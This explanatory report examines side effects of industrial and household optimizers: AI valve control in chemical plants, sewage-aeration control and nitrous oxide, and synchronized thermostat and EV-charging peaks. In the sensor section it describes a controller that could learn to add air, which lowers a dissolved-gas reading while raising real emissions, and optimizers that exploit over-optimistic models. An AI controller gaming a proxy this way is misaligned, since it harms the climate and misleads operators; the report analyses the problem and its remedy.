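All the performance figures come from the operator or the vendor. Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's coverage of the talk, and Donepudi and colleagues work for Yokogawa or its subsidiary KBC. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), a Yokogawa executive says the company checked the model against Japanese government guidelines on AI reliability. Managers from Yokogawa and from the plant's owner at the time had served on the committee that wrote those guidelines. These ties don't make the results false, but no outside group appears to have audited them.

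The lack of reported harm is still believable because the task was narrow. The controller had only two valves. If each had five possible moves, as in the tank experiment, the controller would choose among 25 combinations, far fewer than BCOOLER had. The plant also measured the level, steam use and product quality, which are the main things a bad choice would affect. Success under these conditions is weak evidence about how a controller would perform with dozens of valves and effects that nobody measures.

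### Wear, neighbouring units and borrowed heat

Valve wear would be the easiest side effect to check. Operators made about four rounds of adjustments an hour. A controller that acted once a minute would make 60, although many might be tiny. The companies have not said how often the program moves the valves. Yokogawa says its AI can reduce the load on equipment, but its example is a furnace heater that overshoots less. Engineers could use the plant's control system logs to compare how far each valve travelled and how often it reversed direction before and after 2022.

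Keeping a column's liquid level steadier can also disturb the units around it. If an extra tonne of liquid enters during one hour, a column whose level is allowed to rise can store some of it and release it later, but if the controller holds the level exactly, the whole tonne has to leave within the hour. Yokkaichi's controller keeps the level within 5% of its target, and staff want to narrow this to 2%, which would leave less room for storage. The companies have published no measurements of flows into neighbouring units. The butadiene stayed within specification, which makes large swings in its purity unlikely.

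The steam saving might also be smaller for the whole site than for the column. If another unit could have used the waste heat that the column now takes, that unit may need more steam. Measuring steam use across the site would show whether this happens. Zhan and colleagues tried to make a similar check for chilled water in their data-centre trial.

### Losing the skill to run the column by hand

If the learned controller at Yokkaichi fails, people have to take over. Staff say they can stop the program and return to normal operation, but for these two valves normal operation meant adjusting them by hand every 15 minutes. Google's data centres and BCOOLER's buildings could fall back on automatic rules.

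Before 2022, the operators together made about 35,000 rounds of adjustments a year. An operator who joined after that may have made hardly any. This lack of practice would matter most if the controller failed during a disturbance, when the column would already be hard to manage.

The Yokogawa executive interviewed in 2023 said the operator "did not need to do anything" once the AI was running. This was probably an exaggeration, since plant staff say a steadier level would reduce operators' workload further. Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, says in *AI's use in chemical plant operations* (Hydrocarbon Processing, 2022) that people still have to monitor the plant from the control room. But monitoring gives them little practice at choosing valve positions.

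The loss of skill could be small. One employee at the plant said people could gain new know-how by watching the program's unexpected valve movements. Experienced operators were also retiring, so the plant would have lost some skill even without AI. Automation protects the plant from that loss while the system works, but it also removes the daily practice that would have trained new operators.

The companies have reported no measurements of operators' skill, so a loss of skill at Yokkaichi is plausible but unconfirmed. The plant could test for it by having each operator control the column manually on a simulator several times a year, including during a simulated disturbance. Comparing the results with records of manual control from before 2022 would show whether operators could still take over when needed.

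### Larger units at Kawasaki and Fadhili

ENEOS has gone further at its Kawasaki refinery, using a different system that it developed with the AI company Preferred Networks. ENEOS (2023) says the system had run a butadiene extraction unit continuously since January 2023, more economically and efficiently than manual operation. In January 2024 the partners extended the system to a unit that separates crude oil into its main fractions. According to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024), the system there tracks 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves at once.

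With five possible moves each, 13 valves would have about 1.2 billion combinations, so engineers could review only a tiny share of them in advance. The crude unit also supplies much of the rest of a refinery, so any disturbance it passes on matters more than one at Yokkaichi.

Yokogawa now uses its FKDPP algorithm for a larger task at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where several FKDPP programs control a unit that removes acidic gases from natural gas with a liquid called amine. Steam then drives the gases out of the amine so it can be reused. The companies introduced the programs in three phases. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15% in initial results, with a detailed evaluation still under way.

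Using less amine and steam could leave more acidic gas in the product, so the evaluation needs to report the product's purity as well as the savings. It also needs to test the programs together, in case they interfere with one another.

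## Sewage treatment: electricity saved and nitrous oxide released

Sewage works clean water with bacteria, many of which need oxygen. Blowing air into the treatment tanks is usually a plant's largest use of electricity. *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins* (Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic, 2026) reports that wastewater treatment uses an estimated 1% to 3% of national electricity in industrialised countries. An optimizer can reduce the bill by supplying less air, or by supplying more when electricity is cheap. But the air supply also affects how much nitrous oxide the bacteria release, which many plants do not measure. Kilogram for kilogram, nitrous oxide warms the climate about 273 times as much as carbon dioxide.

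### How bacteria remove nitrogen

Most of the nitrogen in sewage arrives as ammonium or soon turns into it. Bacteria remove it in two stages:

with oxygen (nitrification): ammonium → nitrite → nitrate

without oxygen (denitrification): nitrate → nitrite → nitric oxide → nitrous oxide → nitrogen gas

Nitrogen gas is harmless and makes up most of the air. Some plants run the two stages in separate tanks, while others switch the air on and off in a single tank.

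Nitrification and denitrification can both release nitrous oxide. It is a by-product of nitrification, and *Nitrification kinetics, N2O emission, and energy use in intermittently aerated hybrid reactor* describes two ways it can form. The bacteria may only partly oxidize hydroxylamine, which forms as they convert ammonium to nitrite, or they may use nitrite in place of oxygen, which turns the nitrite into nitrous oxide. In denitrification, nitrous oxide is a normal intermediate product, and it builds up if the bacteria make it faster than they turn it into nitrogen gas. This can happen when stray oxygen interrupts the process or when the bacteria run short of organic matter to feed on.

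Too little oxygen in the first stage can therefore increase nitrous oxide emissions, as can a little oxygen in the second. *Microbes and Climate Change* reports that emissions in conventional plants peak in the low-oxygen zones between the two stages. Unsteady aeration also causes emissions, because nitrous oxide that forms while the blowers are off stays dissolved in the water until they restart and the bubbles carry it into the air.

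Aboobakar, Cartmell and colleagues at Cranfield University and the British water company Severn Trent warned early on that plants were lowering oxygen to reduce energy costs, and that this could trigger nitrous oxide production. Valipoor, Kelterer and colleagues (2025) point out that better operation can reduce the gas but cannot eliminate it.

### The break-even calculation

Suppose an optimizer saves 2,000 kWh of electricity a day. If generating each kilowatt-hour emits 0.2 kg of carbon dioxide, the saving avoids 400 kg a day.

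Now suppose the plant receives 1,000 kg of nitrogen a day. The share that escapes as nitrous oxide is the plant's emission factor. If this rises by 0.1 percentage point, another 1 kg of nitrogen escapes each day. Nitrogen makes up 28/44 of the weight of nitrous oxide, so the added warming is:

1 kg × (44 ÷ 28) × 273 = 429 kg of CO2-equivalent

CO2-equivalent is the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming. The extra nitrous oxide slightly outweighs the 400 kg saving, but the electricity meter shows only the saving.

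The cleaner the electricity, the smaller the rise that cancels the benefit:

| Carbon dioxide per kWh | Avoided by saving 2,000 kWh | Rise in emission factor that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 kg | 800 kg | 0.19 percentage points |
| 0.2 kg | 400 kg | 0.09 percentage points |
| 0.034 kg (France) | 68 kg | 0.016 percentage points |

The French figure comes from the control-software company Purecontrol (2025), which reports that saving 1,200 megawatt-hours in Rennes avoided 41 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

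These rises are much smaller than the differences between plants. A technical report from DANVA, the Danish water utilities' association, cites full-scale emission factors from 0 to 14.6%. The rises are also hard to detect. *Enhancing the interpretability of spatially variable N2O model predictions with soft sensors* (Raeisi Gahrouei, Ramin and colleagues, 2026) puts measurement uncertainty at 10% to 25%. For a plant with an emission factor of 1%, that is 0.1 to 0.25 percentage points, at least as much as the rise that cancels the saving in the main example. A steady error matters less when an operator compares two readings from the same sensor.

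### What the models predict

*The trade-off between N2O emission and energy saving through aeration control* (Abulimiti, Wang and colleagues, 2022) models a full-scale plant, using a year of hourly water-quality data for calibration. It compares a low oxygen level of 1 to 2 milligrams per litre with an "ultralow" level of 0.2 to 1.

With the current energy mix, total emissions were lowest when the oxygen setpoint was ultralow and changed frequently. Reducing aeration was worthwhile despite the nitrous oxide, as long as oxygen did not fall below 0.2 milligrams per litre. Above that level, how often the setpoint changed made no significant difference to nitrous oxide, methane or the quality of the treated water.

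The ultralow level loses its advantage as electricity gets cleaner. Abulimiti and colleagues expect that by 2050 it will cause 3.6% to 4.2% more emissions than the low level, with nitrous oxide making up 61.6% of the total. They therefore regard the ultralow level as a transitional measure. On a grid as clean as France's, it may already cause more emissions than the low level at some plants.

It would be easy to require an optimizer to keep dissolved oxygen at or above 0.2 milligrams per litre, since plants commonly measure it. But a sensor measures only one spot, and the level elsewhere in a large tank may be lower.

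An optimizer could also predict nitrous oxide with a learned model. Simethy and colleagues built a simulator that learns from plant data and predicts the effects of proposed changes in aeration. They warn that such a simulator can be accurate on average and still keep approving unsafe changes when they differ from how the plant has run before. A program searching for the cheapest approved setting could therefore pick one that releases too much nitrous oxide.

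The remedy is to simulate the same proposal again, dividing the period at the moments when the aeration or the inflow changes. If the two results differ, the program does not approve the proposal and shows the operator which change caused the difference. This check caught 93 of the 187 proposals that the simulator had wrongly approved, or about half. A version that divided the period without regard to these changes caught only 20.

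### Measurements at working plants

The most direct full-scale test of low oxygen took place at Green Bay in the United States. Gutenberger, Downing and colleagues (2025), in *Emissions, Energy, and Performance*, compared two tanks. Engineers kept one at 3 milligrams of oxygen per litre. They lowered the other in steps from 3 to 0.3 over seven months, then let it vary between 0.2 and 0.8 for four months. At low oxygen, the second tank needed 22% to 30% less air for the same load.

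Nitrous oxide rose when oxygen fell to 0.5 milligrams per litre, then returned to about its earlier level as the system adapted. A test of a few weeks might have recorded the rise but missed the recovery. Short boiler tests have the opposite problem, because they end before corrosion appears. An optimizer that keeps changing the oxygen level might never give the bacteria time to adapt.

The evidence on nitrous oxide is weaker than the evidence on air. Both nitrous oxide sensors were in the low-oxygen tank, so their readings could only be compared with earlier readings from the same tank. A probe failed in August, and the results do not cover cold weather. EnviroMix, which supplied the control strategy, also took part in the study. Gutenberger and colleagues did find that aeration intensity strongly affected how much of the gas left the water, and they stress that it is important to keep that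 intensity stable.

At some other plants, better control has reduced nitrous oxide, sometimes along with electricity use. *Mitigating nitrous oxide emissions* describes a full-scale plant where measures to reduce the gas also cut the energy used for aeration by 20%, without affecting nutrient removal. The Swiss water research institute Eawag found that large reductions were possible and that the measures improved the treated water. *Nitrous Oxide Emission from Full-Scale Anammox-Driven Wastewater Treatment Systems*, a review, cites a conventional plant where oxygen control cut the amount of gas produced through one route by 35%. A plant that uses too much air may be able to cut both energy use and emissions by using less, because surplus oxygen can interrupt denitrification and extra bubbles drive dissolved gas out of the water.

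*Dynamically predicting nitrous oxide emissions in a full-scale industrial activated sludge reactor* (2025) reports the largest of these reductions, at the biggest industrial wastewater system in Northern Europe. The plant applied aeration settings chosen with a model based on the known biology and chemistry, and the emission factor fell from 1.4% to as little as 0.4%. This could avoid more than 15,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent a year. Emissions depended partly on how quickly the oxygen supply changed and how long each period of aeration lasted.

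No published study appears to have measured a learned controller raising nitrous oxide at a full-scale plant. The closest case is the temporary rise at Green Bay, where engineers rather than a learned controller chose the oxygen levels. An increase elsewhere could have gone unnoticed, because few studies have measured the gas continuously at full-scale plants for long periods (King County, *Nitrous Oxide Emissions*).

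### The Rennes trial

Rennes Métropole, the public authority for the area around the French city of Rennes, began using Purecontrol's software in 2020 to save electricity. France Environnement reported a plan for the software to control the authority's plants in real time without human intervention, which was expected to save about 10%. By the end of 2023 the software ran nine plants. Neither the authority nor Purecontrol appears to have published measurements that show whether nitrous oxide emissions changed at those plants when the software began running them.

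The authority then had the controller take nitrous oxide into account. Purecontrol announced a project to measure emissions at Beaurade, the area's largest plant, and then control them. The new control began in April 2024, according to Rennes Métropole's annual report, *Rapport sur le prix et la qualité du service d'assainissement*.

*Cutting Wastewater GHGs*, by Isle Utilities, the consultancy that organised the trial, describes how the system worked. Sensors in the aeration tanks continuously measured dissolved nitrous oxide. Cobalt Water Global used the readings to train a model that predicts emissions, mainly from the water's flow, temperature and ammonium content. Purecontrol's program combined these predictions with its own forecasts and sent new aeration setpoints every minute. Cobalt's risk model had already been used in the Netherlands, at a plant in Eindhoven that cut emissions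 by 30%, according to Envirotech Online's *Using real-time nitrite monitoring to understand and reduce nitrous oxide emissions*.

The system had two modes. The economic mode prioritized cost within an energy budget, and the environmental mode was designed to cut greenhouse gases as much as possible. Rennes Métropole, the public authority, chose which to use. This made the conflict between cost and emissions explicit, instead of hiding the decision in a weight chosen by the supplier.

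The system could also save money by supplying only as much air as necessary when electricity was expensive, then aerating more in cheap hours to prepare for the next peak. This makes the air supply less steady, which the Green Bay results suggest could increase emissions. Isle Utilities reports one set of results for the whole trial, without separating the modes. Running the modes in alternate weeks, with the same sensors, would have shown whether the cheaper one released more nitrous oxide.

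Purecontrol's *Reducing N2O emissions in WWTPs* (2026) gives clearer figures for Saint-Erblon, a smaller plant in the same area. The system avoided 1.25 kg of nitrous oxide a day there, about half the emissions of the treatment line that had sensors. Using a warming factor of 300, Purecontrol counts this as 375 kg of CO2-equivalent a day, which it says is about three times the emissions from the plant's electricity use.

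Reducing nitrous oxide emissions can take more electricity, so the authority allowed energy use to rise by up to 10%. Based on Purecontrol's comparison, the plant uses roughly 4,200 kWh a day. An extra 10% would add 420 kWh a day, which emits only about 13 kg of carbon dioxide on the French grid. The climate benefit is far larger than those added emissions, but the authority still has to pay for the electricity. Boris Gueguen, its sanitation director, says how much to spend is a political choice.

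### Checking the claimed savings

Isle Utilities reports that the Beaurade trial saved about 20% of electricity and avoided nearly 25,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. Readers can test both figures against the authority's annual report.

Beaurade's electricity use rose by 3% in the year the new control began, from 9.07 gigawatt-hours in 2023 to 9.36 in 2024, not counting its separate sludge-treatment unit. The 20% saving might apply only to the blowers, to a shorter period or to an estimate of what the old controls would have used. If the blowers take half of the plant's electricity, saving 20% of that from April to December would have cut the year's total by about 7%. The annual totals do not confirm the saving, although heavier rain or a larger load could have hidden some of it.

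The 25,000 tonnes cannot come from electricity. Saving 20% of the whole plant's use, about 1.8 gigawatt-hours, would avoid only about 62 tonnes a year on the French grid. Almost all the rest would have to be nitrous oxide:

1. Dividing 25,000 tonnes by 273 gives about 92 tonnes of nitrous oxide, which contains 58 tonnes of nitrogen.
2. Beaurade's load in 2024 was equivalent to 298,630 people. At an assumed 12 grams of nitrogen per person per day, it receives about 1,300 tonnes a year.
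3. Avoiding 58 tonnes in a year would therefore mean cutting the emission factor by about 4.5 percentage points.

Isle Utilities' *Real-Time N₂O Control Helps Utilities Reduce Wastewater Climate Emissions* says the plant avoided this amount "during the trial", but does not give the trial's length. If the trial lasted two years, the emission factor would have had to fall by 2.2 percentage points, still more than twice the one-point fall at the Northern European industrial plant. Purecontrol claims reductions of up to 50%. For the reported amount to be right with a 50% reduction, Beaurade must previously have released about 9% of its nitrogen as nitrous oxide if the trial lasted one year, or 4.5% if it lasted two. Such emission factors would be exceptional, though other plants have reported them.

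The results from Saint-Erblon suggest a much smaller saving. Avoiding 375 kg a day comes to 137 tonnes a year. Beaurade treats about six times the load, so a proportional saving would be roughly 820 tonnes a year. If the instrumented line at Saint-Erblon were one of four, and the others saved as much, the figure for Beaurade would rise to about 3,300 tonnes.

A saving of 25,000 tonnes in one or two years at Beaurade is therefore implausible, unless the plant's initial emissions were exceptionally high. Isle Utilities publishes neither the starting emission factor nor the calculation. The total might include other sites or future years, or it might be a mistake. A saving of several hundred to a few thousand tonnes a year would fit the other evidence better.

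Isle Utilities' terms for these trials give some protection against a poor result. It agrees targets in advance and lends money to the technology supplier, which repays the loan only if the trial meets the targets. However, the supplier writes the final report, which Isle Utilities then assesses, and both companies gain if other utilities adopt the technology.

### Adding a sensor for an unmeasured harm

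Once a plant measures nitrous oxide, its controller can take the gas into account. The gas is also easier to include in an objective than wear or corrosion, because it and electricity share a common unit:

total emissions = electricity used × carbon dioxide per kWh + nitrous oxide released × 273

A controller that minimized this total would reduce aeration only where doing so helped the climate. But plants pay for electricity and often pay nothing for emitting nitrous oxide, so a controller that minimized cost would still ignore the gas unless the operator set a limit on it.

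Sensor position affects which nitrous oxide emissions a controller can detect. At the Kralingseveer plant in the Netherlands, covers over the tanks let researchers collect the gas from whole reactors instead of sampling small patches of water. Raeisi Gahrouei and colleagues analysed 229 days of these measurements. The first tank released about a quarter of the measured nitrous oxide, and its emissions had almost no correlation with those from the two later tanks. A controller that relied on sensors in the later tanks could therefore increase emissions in the first without detecting the change.

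Many sensors measure the nitrous oxide dissolved in the water, but the harm comes from the gas that escapes. Blowing in more air drives gas out of the water, which lowers the reading but increases emissions. A controller rewarded for a low reading could learn to add more air. To prevent this, engineers can use the reading and the airflow to estimate how much gas escapes, and give the controller that estimate instead.

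Limiting a variable that is easier to measure would be a poor substitute for limiting nitrous oxide itself. A project at Avedøre in Denmark, supported by the water-sector development programme VUDP, found that none of the process variables it examined was strongly related to the rate of emission. At Kralingseveer, machine-learning models predicted emissions fairly accurately, but dissolved oxygen contributed little to their predictions, and the other variables that mattered most differed from model to model.

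Purecontrol's nitrous oxide module uses a model built from operating data, and the company's *Reduction of N₂O emissions in wastewater treatment plants* describes on-site measurement as an optional addition. Purecontrol argues that sensors are expensive, need a lot of maintenance and detect the gas only after it has formed. A model can give earlier warning of a problem, but an optimizer tends to choose settings where its model's predictions are too optimistic, so the plant still needs regular measurements.

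New European rules will soon require more sewage plants to monitor nitrous oxide and methane. Purecontrol says the rules cover plants serving the equivalent of more than 10,000 people. It also reports that the Netherlands is moving to require continuous sensors at about 60 large plants, and that Denmark is aiming to cut emissions by 50% at plants serving the equivalent of more than 30,000 people. *Pursuing Low Cost Operational Changes to Mitigate Nitrous Oxide* describes how Halton Region, in Canada, installed sensors at its two largest plants in early 2024 to test changes in operation.

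To find out whether an optimizer affects emissions, operators need to measure them before switching it on, preferably for a full year because emissions vary with the seasons. A plant that already uses an optimizer can return to its old controls for several weeks at a time and compare emissions under the two systems, giving the bacteria time to adapt after each change.

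## Smart thermostats and car chargers that switch on together

The optimizers described so far each ran one plant, where an operator could measure the total result. A smart thermostat or car charger controls a single device and optimizes only for that household's comfort and bill. The grid has to supply all the households at once, so a setting that saves money in every home can still overload the street's transformer.

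### Load diversity

Suppose a town has 10,000 heat pumps that draw 5 kW each when running, and on a cold night each one runs 40% of the time. If they switch on and off independently, about 4,000 are running at any moment, and together they draw about 20 MW. This total varies little because the random differences between homes mostly cancel out. Its standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.4 × 0.6), or about 49 heat pumps, which is 0.25 MW. If all 10,000 start together, they draw 50 MW.

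Engineers call this averaging "load diversity". They rely on it when sizing cables and transformers, which would otherwise have to be large enough for every device in the area to run at once.

Diversity is weaker in small groups. Ten heat pumps draw 20 kW on average, but about 5% of the time seven or more run together by chance, drawing at least 35 kW. Diversity is still valuable on an ordinary street. *Electric vehicle charging under household power tariffs and spot prices* (Perotti, Lundblad and colleagues, 2026) used the driving and charging records of 139 electric cars in Sweden. Each car's charging peaked at 7.1 kW on average, but the whole group never drew more than 1.17 kW per car, about a sixth as much.

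Synchronization destroys that advantage without adding a single device.

### How a saving at home raises the total

On a night when it is 0 °C outside, keeping one of the town's houses at 20 °C from 11 pm to 7 am takes an average of 2 kW, or 16 kWh in total. A thermostat that saves energy could instead turn the heating off at 11 pm, let the house cool to between 17 and 18 °C, and run the heat pump at full power from 4 am. The house would be back at 20 °C by 7 am and would have used 15 kWh, about 6% less, because a cooler house loses less heat.

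If all 10,000 homes do this, the town saves 10 MWh a night. But instead of a steady 20 MW, its heat pumps draw nothing until 4 am and then 50 MW for the next three hours. Every thermostat works as intended, but the grid needs two and a half times the capacity to supply the heat pumps.

The savings in real homes are disputed. The journalist Sofia Quaglia reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency estimates them at about 8%, or $50 a year. She also cites a 2022 study of 1,385 households, half of them with smart thermostats, that found no significant difference between the two groups.

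### The morning peak in New York

In *Unintended consequences of smart thermostats in the transition to electrified heating* (2022), Zachary Lee and Max Zhang of Cornell University looked for this pattern. They used data from 2,200 New York customers of the thermostat maker Ecobee who had agreed to share it (Rives, 2022, *Smart thermostats could complicate transition from fossil fuels, study finds*). Ecobee's data programme records the setpoint, indoor temperature and heating system's running time every five minutes. Lee's published code, *smart-heat*, turns such records into a profile of heating demand over the day.

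Lee and Zhang compared their profile with earlier estimates of heating demand. Those estimates agreed fairly well with one another across methods and regions, but the Ecobee homes differed from them. Utility Dive quotes the paper as finding a "40% increase in the daily average morning peak", which Lee and Zhang attribute to heating systems recovering from automatic night-time setbacks that earlier studies had not accounted for. High daily peaks were also more frequent, and the overall peak was higher. Rives instead describes the 40% as a rise in the homes' energy use at around 6:05 am.

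The study did not compare the same homes with and without smart thermostats, so differences in the houses or the methods may explain part of the gap. But the timing fits the thermostat explanation, since the peak comes about an hour before daylight, when thermostats warm houses for people about to get up. The homes may also be atypical. *Who heeds the call to conserve in an energy emergency?* (2026), which also uses smart thermostat data, raises the concern that early buyers differ from the general population.

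Lee and Zhang measured a peak in heating. It becomes a peak in electricity demand only where heat pumps or electric heaters provide the heat, and in 2022 few homes had heat pumps. "I'm not saying we have this problem right now," Zhang told Utility Dive. The harm to the grid was a projection. The heating peak matters more as more homes switch to electric heating, and New York's grid operator expects annual demand to peak in winter rather than summer starting sometime in the mid-2030s.

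A dawn peak would also affect emissions. Solar panels produce nothing at that hour, so Lee expected gas and other fossil-fuel plants to meet much of the extra demand. Wind could supply some of it instead, because average wind speeds in the study were highest when heating demand was highest.

### Timers, defaults and learning

Thermostats can switch heat pumps on together even without machine learning. If plain timers are all set to 6 am, every heat pump starts then, but they finish at different times because some houses warm up faster than others.

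A thermostat that learns how quickly its house warms up starts heating just early enough to reach the set temperature on time. To reach 20 °C by 7 am, a house that needs three hours starts at 4 am and one that needs an hour starts at 6 am, so both heat pumps are running between 6 and 7. Electricity demand therefore rises earlier and more gradually than with a timer, but its peak can be just as high. Learning could lower the peak if each thermostat adapted to its own household's waking time instead of using a shared default.

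Lee and Zhang's 40% figure covers both kinds of control and does not separate out the share of the peak that comes from learning. Their explanation, recovery from a setback, would apply to either kind.

Default settings matter because many people leave them alone. *Who Programs Their Thermostat and How?*, by Méndez, Meier and colleagues, analysed nine years of Ecobee data from 1,263 homes in California. The three factory modes, Home, Sleep and Away, accounted for 94.3% of all hourly records. In 63.4% of the homes, people used only those modes, kept similar temperatures in all of them and showed no sign of revisiting their settings. These figures are based on the modes' names, and a household could change the hours of "Sleep" without renaming it.

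California's climate also limits the effect. In homes that passively kept the default settings, the median indoor temperature was about 72°F in Home mode and 70°F in Sleep mode, so they needed little reheating in the morning. Another 28 homes, mostly heating rather than cooling, let the temperature fall by 5 to 7°F at night. The New York result probably depends on cold nights and large overnight setbacks like these.

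### Cheap hours and new charging peaks

The evidence on car charging is better because researchers have run experiments. Many electricity suppliers offer time-of-use tariffs, which make electricity cheaper during fixed hours, usually at night. Drivers respond by setting timers, so their cars all start charging when the cheap period begins.

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition*, a field experiment with 202 car owners in Alberta, Canada, from July to December 2023. Hirth (2026) gives the details in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, a review and simulation study. One group earned 3.5 cents for each kilowatt-hour they charged at home between 10 pm and 6 am or between 10 am and 2 pm. For a second group, a central program managed the charging.

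Bailey and colleagues then assigned the cars' actual charging records to simulated transformers, each with a capacity of 12 to 24 kW and serving ten cars, and counted how often the combined load exceeded capacity. The cheap-hour reward moved charging away from the old peak but created a larger new one. Overloads in the off-peak hours rose by 133%, and total overloads more than doubled. Managed charging halved the number of overloads.

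Grid records from Denmark show overloads on real equipment. Hirth cites a study that covers one week in April 2025 at a residential substation with many electric cars, along with industrial sites on the same company's network. Of the overloads, 76% occurred at night, when prices are low and the grid is normally quiet. Load was up to 50% above the transformer's rating.

Five of the six field studies in Hirth's review found a new peak. In one, a British study with charging data from 96 households, the new peak came at around 1 am. In network simulations based on that data, the night peak exceeded the evening peak once more than about 30% of households had an electric car.

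### Charging by the hourly price

Newer chargers follow the hourly wholesale price instead of a fixed cheap period. Perotti and colleagues modelled what would happen in Sweden if every private car were electric and the chargers in houses minimized their owners' bills. They built synthetic local grids for 5.1 million customers using real household demand, and calibrated them on data from network companies. They compared three cases: charging as drivers actually had, charging at the lowest wholesale price, and charging that also accounted for a monthly fee on each household's highest power use.

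| Result with all cars electric | Actual charging habits | Lowest price | Lowest price with peak fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the median transformer's annual peak | 44% | 166% | 70% |
| Customers whose transformer is overloaded at least once a year | 0.5% | 42% | 6.9% |
| Local networks needing a larger or extra transformer | 730 | 53,900 | 6,800 |
| Extra transformer capacity, as a share of the total | 0.6% | 72% | 7% |

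Overloads in the lowest-price case came mainly between 10 pm and 5 am, most often around 3 am. When a quarter of the cars were electric, price-driven charging was hardly worse than ordinary charging, but when half were electric, it overloaded transformers serving 16% of customers. A small trial in an area with few electric cars could therefore show no side effect.

Several assumptions make the lowest-price case an upper estimate. The model scheduled charging with the whole year's prices, journeys and household demand known in advance, and it allowed charging at up to 11 kW, while the real cars averaged 4.7 kW at home. The real drivers differed more from one another, although 37% of them already had hourly contracts. Those drivers did 59% of their home charging between 10 pm and 6 am, compared with 40% for the others, and concentrated it between midnight and 3 am.

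Hirth raises a more basic objection. Perotti and colleagues used actual 2024 prices, which could not change in response to the charging. If millions of cars charge in the cheapest hour, they push up its price until another hour is just as cheap, and charging spreads out. Batteries that trade on wholesale prices have the same effect. Of the 38 simulation studies Hirth reviewed, 34 ignored this feedback.

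Hirth simulated 100 German homes on one transformer, half of them with a car that could charge or feed power back depending on the price. With prices fixed at their 2025 values, the peak rose by 260%, even after allowing for the cars' extra electricity use. When prices responded to the national fleet, the peak rose by only 5% with that allowance and about 25% without it.

The result depends on electric cars being spread evenly, because demand from one affluent suburb hardly affects a national price. When the national fleet was a quarter of the size but the local street had just as many cars, the peak rose by 78%. The result also depends on retailers anticipating the cars' response when buying electricity, and Hirth says anecdotal evidence suggests they do not do so today.

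The feedback has little effect on drivers whose cheap hours are fixed, because they have no reason to shift their charging when the wholesale price changes during the night. Hirth's argument therefore weakens the forecasts for hourly pricing more than it weakens the findings from Alberta.

### Restarting after a demand-response event

In a demand-response programme, a utility pays customers to use less electricity when the grid is short of power, and often adjusts their thermostats remotely. The devices stop together and, unless something prevents it, restart together.

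Suppose the utility switches off the town's 10,000 heat pumps from 6 to 7 pm. Demand falls by 20 MW for an hour, but every house cools slightly. At 7 pm all the heat pumps start at full power and draw 50 MW, which is 30 MW more than usual. Each heat pump has missed 2 kWh of electricity and can draw 3 kW above its normal use, so the surge lasts about 40 minutes. Engineers call this a rebound peak, which is different from the rebound effect, where greater efficiency leads to extra use.

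The programme has met its target, which covers only the hour from 6 to 7. If other demand is still high at 7, the later peak may be worse than the one the programme avoided.

Bringing the devices back gradually reduces the surge. NREL, a US energy laboratory, simulated thermostat control in large offices. One option returned temperature settings to normal over two hours to avoid a higher peak after the event. The controls cut the median daily peak by 2% to 5%. In the heat-pump example, spreading the missed 20 MWh over two hours would add 10 MW to normal demand, but the last houses to restart would stay cool for longer.

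Customers also override the plan. Méndez and colleagues cite earlier research in which overrides cancelled nearly half of the potential reduction during such events. An override reduces the relief, but it also leaves one fewer device to restart with the rest.

### Britain's random delay

The UK's *Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* address synchronized starts by requiring chargers to wait for a random period of up to 10 minutes each time charging is due to start or its power is due to change. Chargers must also support delays of up to 30 minutes, with a maximum that can be changed remotely. The owner can cancel the delay, and it does not apply if something else has already imposed an equivalent one or while the charger is providing certain demand-response services. UK government guidance says the rules cover charge points sold in Great Britain for private use at home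 or at work.

The random delay makes drivers wait only five minutes on average. It slows the rise in demand but does little to lower the peak. If 10,000 chargers of 7 kW start at midnight, demand jumps by 70 MW at once. With the random delay, it rises by 7 MW a minute, which gives power stations time to respond. But if each car charges for two hours, all of them are still charging together from 12:10 to 2 am, and the peak is still 70 MW. A 30-minute delay would not change that. Spreading the starts over six hours would reduce the peak to about 23 MW, but some cars would not finish until 8 am.

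Zhang makes a similar distinction for heat pumps. Cornell's graduate housing uses random delays to prevent sudden surges on its small network. Zhang regards preventing surges as easy compared with finding enough clean electricity for the whole morning.

The British regulations also define default charging hours and treat 8 to 11 am and 4 to 10 pm on weekdays as peak hours. Defaults that avoid those hours reduce demand during the evening peak, but they also steer many chargers towards the same part of the night.

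### Staggered prices and peak fees

Hirth cites a simulation of 2,059 homes in South Australia in which every car was electric and every owner used a tariff with cheap power from 1 am. Charging overloaded 34 of the 56 transformers, compared with 5 under a flat price. Starting the cheap hours at different times for different households avoided the overloads.

This costs little in equipment, but neighbours pay different prices at the same hour, which some may consider unfair. The supplier also has to stagger the times within each street, because if a whole district had the same window, national demand would be smoother but all the cars on each local transformer would still charge at once.

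A fee on each household's peak power encourages slower charging. Perotti and colleagues used the average fee among 24 Swedish network companies, €7.40 a month for each kilowatt of a household's highest use. At that rate, charging at 11 kW instead of 4 kW could add about €52 to a monthly bill. The fee avoided about 90% of the new transformer capacity that price-driven charging would have required. However, about 14 times as many customers still had an overloaded transformer as with ordinary charging, because households charged more slowly but all during the same hours. Perotti and colleagues suggest that a fee on the combined peak of a group of homes may be necessary.

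A badly timed fee can simply move the peak. Hirth describes a randomized Dutch trial with 600 households in which one version of the fee applied to power use above 5 kW between 5 pm and 2 am. Drivers waited until after 2 am and charged just as fast. For groups of ten homes, the new overloads outweighed the relief earlier in the night.

### Central coordination

A central program can give each car its own time slot, which is how managed charging halved overloads in Alberta. Bailey and colleagues report that drivers there tolerated it well. Brattle's *Demonstrating the Full Value of Managed Electric Vehicle Charging* (2026), a consultancy study, estimates that active management would let local grids support 1.3 to 3.2 times as many electric cars and could postpone upgrades by up to 10 years where capacity is short. Active management requires a communications link to every charger, up-to-date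 information about local transformers, and drivers who are willing to give up some control.

Coordinating chargers helps the local grid only if the coordinator's objective includes the grid. Some retailers already control customers' charging according to the wholesale price, in return for cheaper electricity. A company with 100,000 chargers of 7 kW can shift 700 MW of demand with one instruction. If its software responds only to the wholesale price, or has a fault, the cars could start charging closer together than they would on their owners' timers.

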